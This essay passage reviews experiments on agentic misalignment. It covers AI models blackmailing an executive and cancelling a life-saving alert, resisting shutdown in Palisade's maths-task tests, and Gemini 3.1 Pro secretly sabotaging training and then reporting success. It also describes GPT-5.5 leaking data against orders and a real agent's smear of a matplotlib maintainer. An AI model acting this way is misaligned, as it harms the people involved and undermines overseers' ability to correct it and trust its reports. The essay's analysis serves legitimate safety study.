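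The study covered 16 models, and models from every developer did something harmful in at least some cases. In a second scenario, the models could leak confidential files to a competitor. In a third, Kyle was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen and a temperature of 67°C, and an automatic alert would call the emergency services unless the model cancelled it. The table shows how often five of the models blackmailed Kyle in the first scenario and left him to die in the third, out of 100 runs each.

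| Model | Blackmailed the executive | Cancelled the emergency alert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

Threatening to reveal an affair is coercion but not violence in our sense, because nobody faces injury. Cancelling the alert to get rid of Kyle is much closer to violence. Five other models took the same test. Claude Sonnet 3.7 never cancelled the alert, GPT-4.5 cancelled it 7% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 3.6 cancelled it 93% of the time.

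The researchers also ran a version in which the model had no reason to want Kyle dead, and they excluded any model that cancelled the alert in more than 1% of those runs. The remaining models almost never cancelled it unless Kyle's death would help them. So the cancellations weren't accidents, and they are what we would expect if killing were only a means to an end.

Anthropic called the server-room scenario "extremely contrived", as Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. The researchers also deliberately made the models choose between failing and causing harm, and they said a real job would usually offer better alternatives. The rates therefore don't measure how often an office assistant would blackmail someone.

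Blackmail and espionage became less common, but did not stop, when researchers instructed the models not to harm people, Live Science reports in *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat*. The instructions included "Do not jeopardize human safety" and a ban on using personal affairs as leverage, according to The Decoder.

Giving the models another way out worked better. In a 2025 experiment by Gomez, ten models blackmailed the executive 38.73% of the time on average. When they could take their concerns to a channel independent of the executive, the rate fell to 1.21%. Hryszko (2026), who summarises this result in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, adds that two of Gomez's models sometimes used the compromising information even when nothing threatened them or their goals. Still, the large drop supports the sceptics' claim that a machine would have better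 things to do than attack people, though it also shows how much that claim depends on the machine having a gentler option.

### Whether the script wrote the ending

Boudry doesn't find the blackmail alarming. He argues that language models are very good at continuing a story, and that every detail of this one pointed to blackmail, "like so many Chekhov's guns". The playwright Anton Chekhov advised that a gun on stage in the first act should go off later, and the affair plays that role in this script. Sympathetic colleagues also mourn the coming shutdown as if a friend were about to be executed, so Boudry would be surprised if the model did not produce a desperate attempt to save its "life".

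Anthropic's researchers also conceded that putting so much important information side by side might have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect. Lynch said his team had gone through hundreds of prompts to get Claude to blackmail anyone. They had to make the chief executive unreachable, have other employees try and fail to change Kyle's mind, and set a deadline.

Lynch was more surprised that prompts written for one Claude model worked unchanged on models from other companies. The blackmail therefore probably wasn't a quirk of that model. But Boudry could still be right, because models trained on much the same books and films might all recognise the same plot.

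A more realistic scenario is a better test. A pseudonymous critic, nostalgebraist, had dismissed the study as unserious and rewrote its scenario to resemble an ordinary change of software supplier. To the critic's surprise, Claude Opus 4 still often schemed to preserve itself. But this seemed to depend heavily on one sentence in the instructions, which told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Lynch replied that in his scenario the behaviour persisted without that sentence.

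In 3,000 trials with four models, Hryszko varied how the instructions described the relationship between the model and the people around it, while keeping its goals and rules the same. With a friendlier description, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of coercion fell from 41.5% to 19.0%. The other models coerced people too rarely for a comparison. Hryszko thinks that training teaches models both to please users and to suspect them, and that they turn to coercion when pleasing people no longer works. The rate could also have fallen simply because a friendlier opening suggested a friendlier story.

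When the researchers asked Claude to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the runs in which it decided the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it decided it was a test. If the models were only playing a part in a story, we might expect them to behave worse when they knew it was fiction. The result suggests that good behaviour in an obvious test may not carry over to a real job. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random. Something else in a run, such as how deeply the model had entered into the role, might have made it more likely both to call the situation real and to blackmail.

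### What the models were trying to protect

Some models wrote in their private reasoning that their survival came first. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such sentences affected the decision to blackmail. They took 20 chains of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four openly available models. They had the model continue from each sentence 100 times, then compared the outcomes when the sentence's content was present with those when it never appeared.

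Sentences about self-preservation had little effect. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003, where 0 means no change. For a model evenly divided between blackmail and one other response, 0.003 would be a shift of about four percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan had more influence. Macar and colleagues conclude that the talk of survival was mostly a rationalisation and the decision came from noticing the leverage and planning how to use it. Their method measures only the effect of what a model writes down, so it can't rule out a motive the model never mentions.

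Some models blackmailed Kyle even when the replacement shared their goals, which fits badly with the idea that they were protecting a goal. Bostrom had argued that software with a goal has little reason to avoid losing one copy if another can finish the work, and Hryszko makes the same point about these experiments. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a model that imitates people, who usually mind being replaced by someone equally competent. The blackmail therefore doesn't clearly demonstrate instrumental convergence, although the goal-conflict versions of the experiment seem to come closer.

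Anthropic's later explanation is close to Boudry's. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations. Claude 4 had learned how to behave in a chat but had seen few examples of working as an agent with tools. They think that in an unfamiliar setting it treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. It behaved considerably worse when they gave the AI a name other than Claude.

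Boudry thinks blackmail in an unconvincingly staged scenario is weak evidence of machines' motives, but Anthropic treated it as a fault to fix.

### How newer models behave

The fault could be fixed, at least in this scenario. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a similar temptation, which reduced the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient training material was conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faced a difficult dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice.

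Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on its agentic misalignment tests, heise reports in *Anthropic finds answer*. But a model can score well on such tests and still misbehave in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell close to zero after training on situations much like the test, but Kutasov and colleagues found that in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained that way.

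Results from other research also vary by model. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a repeat of the blackmail and espionage scenarios in which newer models mostly refused, and it calls for harder, less well-known scenarios. *TrustMI* (2026) reports that the open model Qwen 3.5 27B took the harmful action in 76% of runs in the blackmail scenario, while five other open models never did. The samples were small enough that the true rate for a model that scored zero could be as high as 13%.

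Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for less familiar failures in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They simulated a research project at Google DeepMind in which the team plans to train a model in a way that would weaken its ability to describe its own internal states. The AI agent working on the project has objected that the trained model could no longer say it withdrew its consent, and the project leader has overruled the agent.

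Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. In one run, it secretly swapped a file so that the training would have no effect, then reported that everything had gone as planned. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked pointed questions. Of the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and only once in 20 runs. Most of the 11 sometimes blocked or altered the work without permission, but told the team.

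In another simulation, a company founder asked GPT-5.5 to tell investors how much money was left, using a figure that hid a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 went along with most of the cover-up. In another, it sent the misleading notice, then found stronger evidence, passed information from the founder's laptop to a lawyer and warned the investors after he told it to stop.

The agents in these cases defied people for reasons many of us would find sympathetic, such as protecting another model or the victims of a fraud. They weren't trying to gain anything for themselves, but their good intentions didn't make them easier to control. Lynch and colleagues warn against using these rates to compare models, because they searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted those scenarios to particular models. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be taking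 a test, but it hid its interference only slightly more often in those runs than in the others.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Blackmail scenarios mix several motives, so Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the safety organisation Palisade Research ran a simpler test. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time, according to Thorstad (2026) in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*.

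When the user's instructions told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instructions added that the models should allow the shutdown even if it interrupted their work. It fell to 2% when the instructions said that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction."

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models reach their answers, suspected that the instructions were confusing, because the user had asked the model both to finish the maths and to let the shutdown go ahead, and it couldn't do both. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows how often the model went straight to shutdown in 1,000 runs of each version.

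| What the researchers told the model | Went straight to shutdown |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before everything else, and requesting the next problem is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No advance instruction, and shutdown comes only after the task | 100% |

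The low figure in the first row makes the model look more resistant than it was, because Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including when the model saved its answers or submitted them early. The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and a related model, o4-mini, neither of which resisted in 500 runs. But those instructions changed both the order of priorities and the explanation of how to comply, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

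The last two rows are the most useful for judging motive. A model that valued survival for its own sake should have resisted most when it was about to be wiped, or at least resisted after it had finished its work. The models did neither, which is consistent with LeCun's claim that a coffee robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee.

Commenters disagreed about whether this was reassuring. One argued that a model that avoids shutdown because it would interrupt its task is behaving exactly as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. He added that clear instructions stop it in that case, but nobody can write an instruction for every harmful shortcut. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a model might well reason this way about a task it has just been given without having any general tendency to preserve itself. The experiment supports the claim that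 models reason this way about an assigned task, but it doesn't test whether they have the general tendency. Avoiding shutdown to finish a task can still cause trouble when the task lasts for months, since the user may have forgotten to say what takes priority.

Thorstad doubts that the tests are good evidence about catastrophe, because they involve one kind of task and no serious harm, and because most of the resistance that remained after the first clarification came from a single model. He is right that finishing a maths problem is very different from endangering humanity. Gemini also had reason to doubt that the shutdown was real. In a third of the runs where it did not comply at once under the original instructions, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

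### Ordering an invasion

Language models have also played national leaders in simulated crises. In earlier war games, models playing against one another or alongside people were often quick to escalate and harder to predict than human players. But the games were so complicated that it was difficult to tell what had prompted a decision. Chupilkin (2025) used a simpler design in *The Prompt War*.

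He told OpenAI's GPT-4o mini that it was the leader of a nuclear-armed power whose advisers had presented a plan to attack another country. He used five crises, including a pre-emptive war and a humanitarian intervention. In each, he varied seven facts between two values, such as the chance of victory and the expected number of civilian deaths, which produced 128 versions of each crisis. He asked the model to rate from 0 to 100 whether it would order the invasion, and ran every version 100 times, for a total of 64,000 answers.

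The average was 34.9, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50. Strong public support at home raised the score by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by about 23. Heavy military or civilian losses, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered it by roughly 5 to 10 points, and civilian deaths had the smallest effect. If the two largest effects add up, the average score was about 11 when public support and the chance of victory were both low, and about 59 when both were high.

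The odds mattered here as they do for the controller of our bottle factory, which attacks only when it is likely enough to win. Most of the other models that Chupilkin tested showed the same pattern, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 was less willing to invade when victory was likely. These other models' average scores also differed widely, even within the same generation, from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.5.

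These answers are weak evidence of whether a model would use force for its own ends. Chupilkin supplied the army, the enemy, the plan and a reason to care about the country's interests. The model had nothing to gain from conquest, and its score may be a prediction of what a typical leader would do. Public support was the most important factor, and a machine acting for itself might not have a public to please. The model was asked only how strongly it favoured invading and couldn't propose a settlement, so we can't tell whether it would have preferred to bargain.

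The results matter more if governments ask such models for advice. If a model recommends an attack, a general faces the same decision whether or not the model wanted anything. All the models in Chupilkin's experiment are now obsolete, so an army would have to test the models it uses.

### A case outside the laboratory

When Anthropic published its study in 2025, it knew of no agentic misalignment in real use, according to a passage Willison quotes. A year later, Lynch and colleagues cited a real case as a warning sign. An AI agent had proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. When a maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reconsidering.

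This real-world case resembles the blackmail at Summit Bridge, but is milder. The agent had a small, harmless goal, and it attacked the reputation of a man who stood in the way. Its only aim seems to have been to change his decision, so we don't need a desire for power to explain what it did.

The agent attacked the man's reputation, and the account mentions no physical injury. The lack of injury is weak evidence that such an agent would avoid hurting people if it could use machinery or weapons. The server-room scenario comes closer to testing this, and seven of the ten models in its results cancelled the alert more than half the time.
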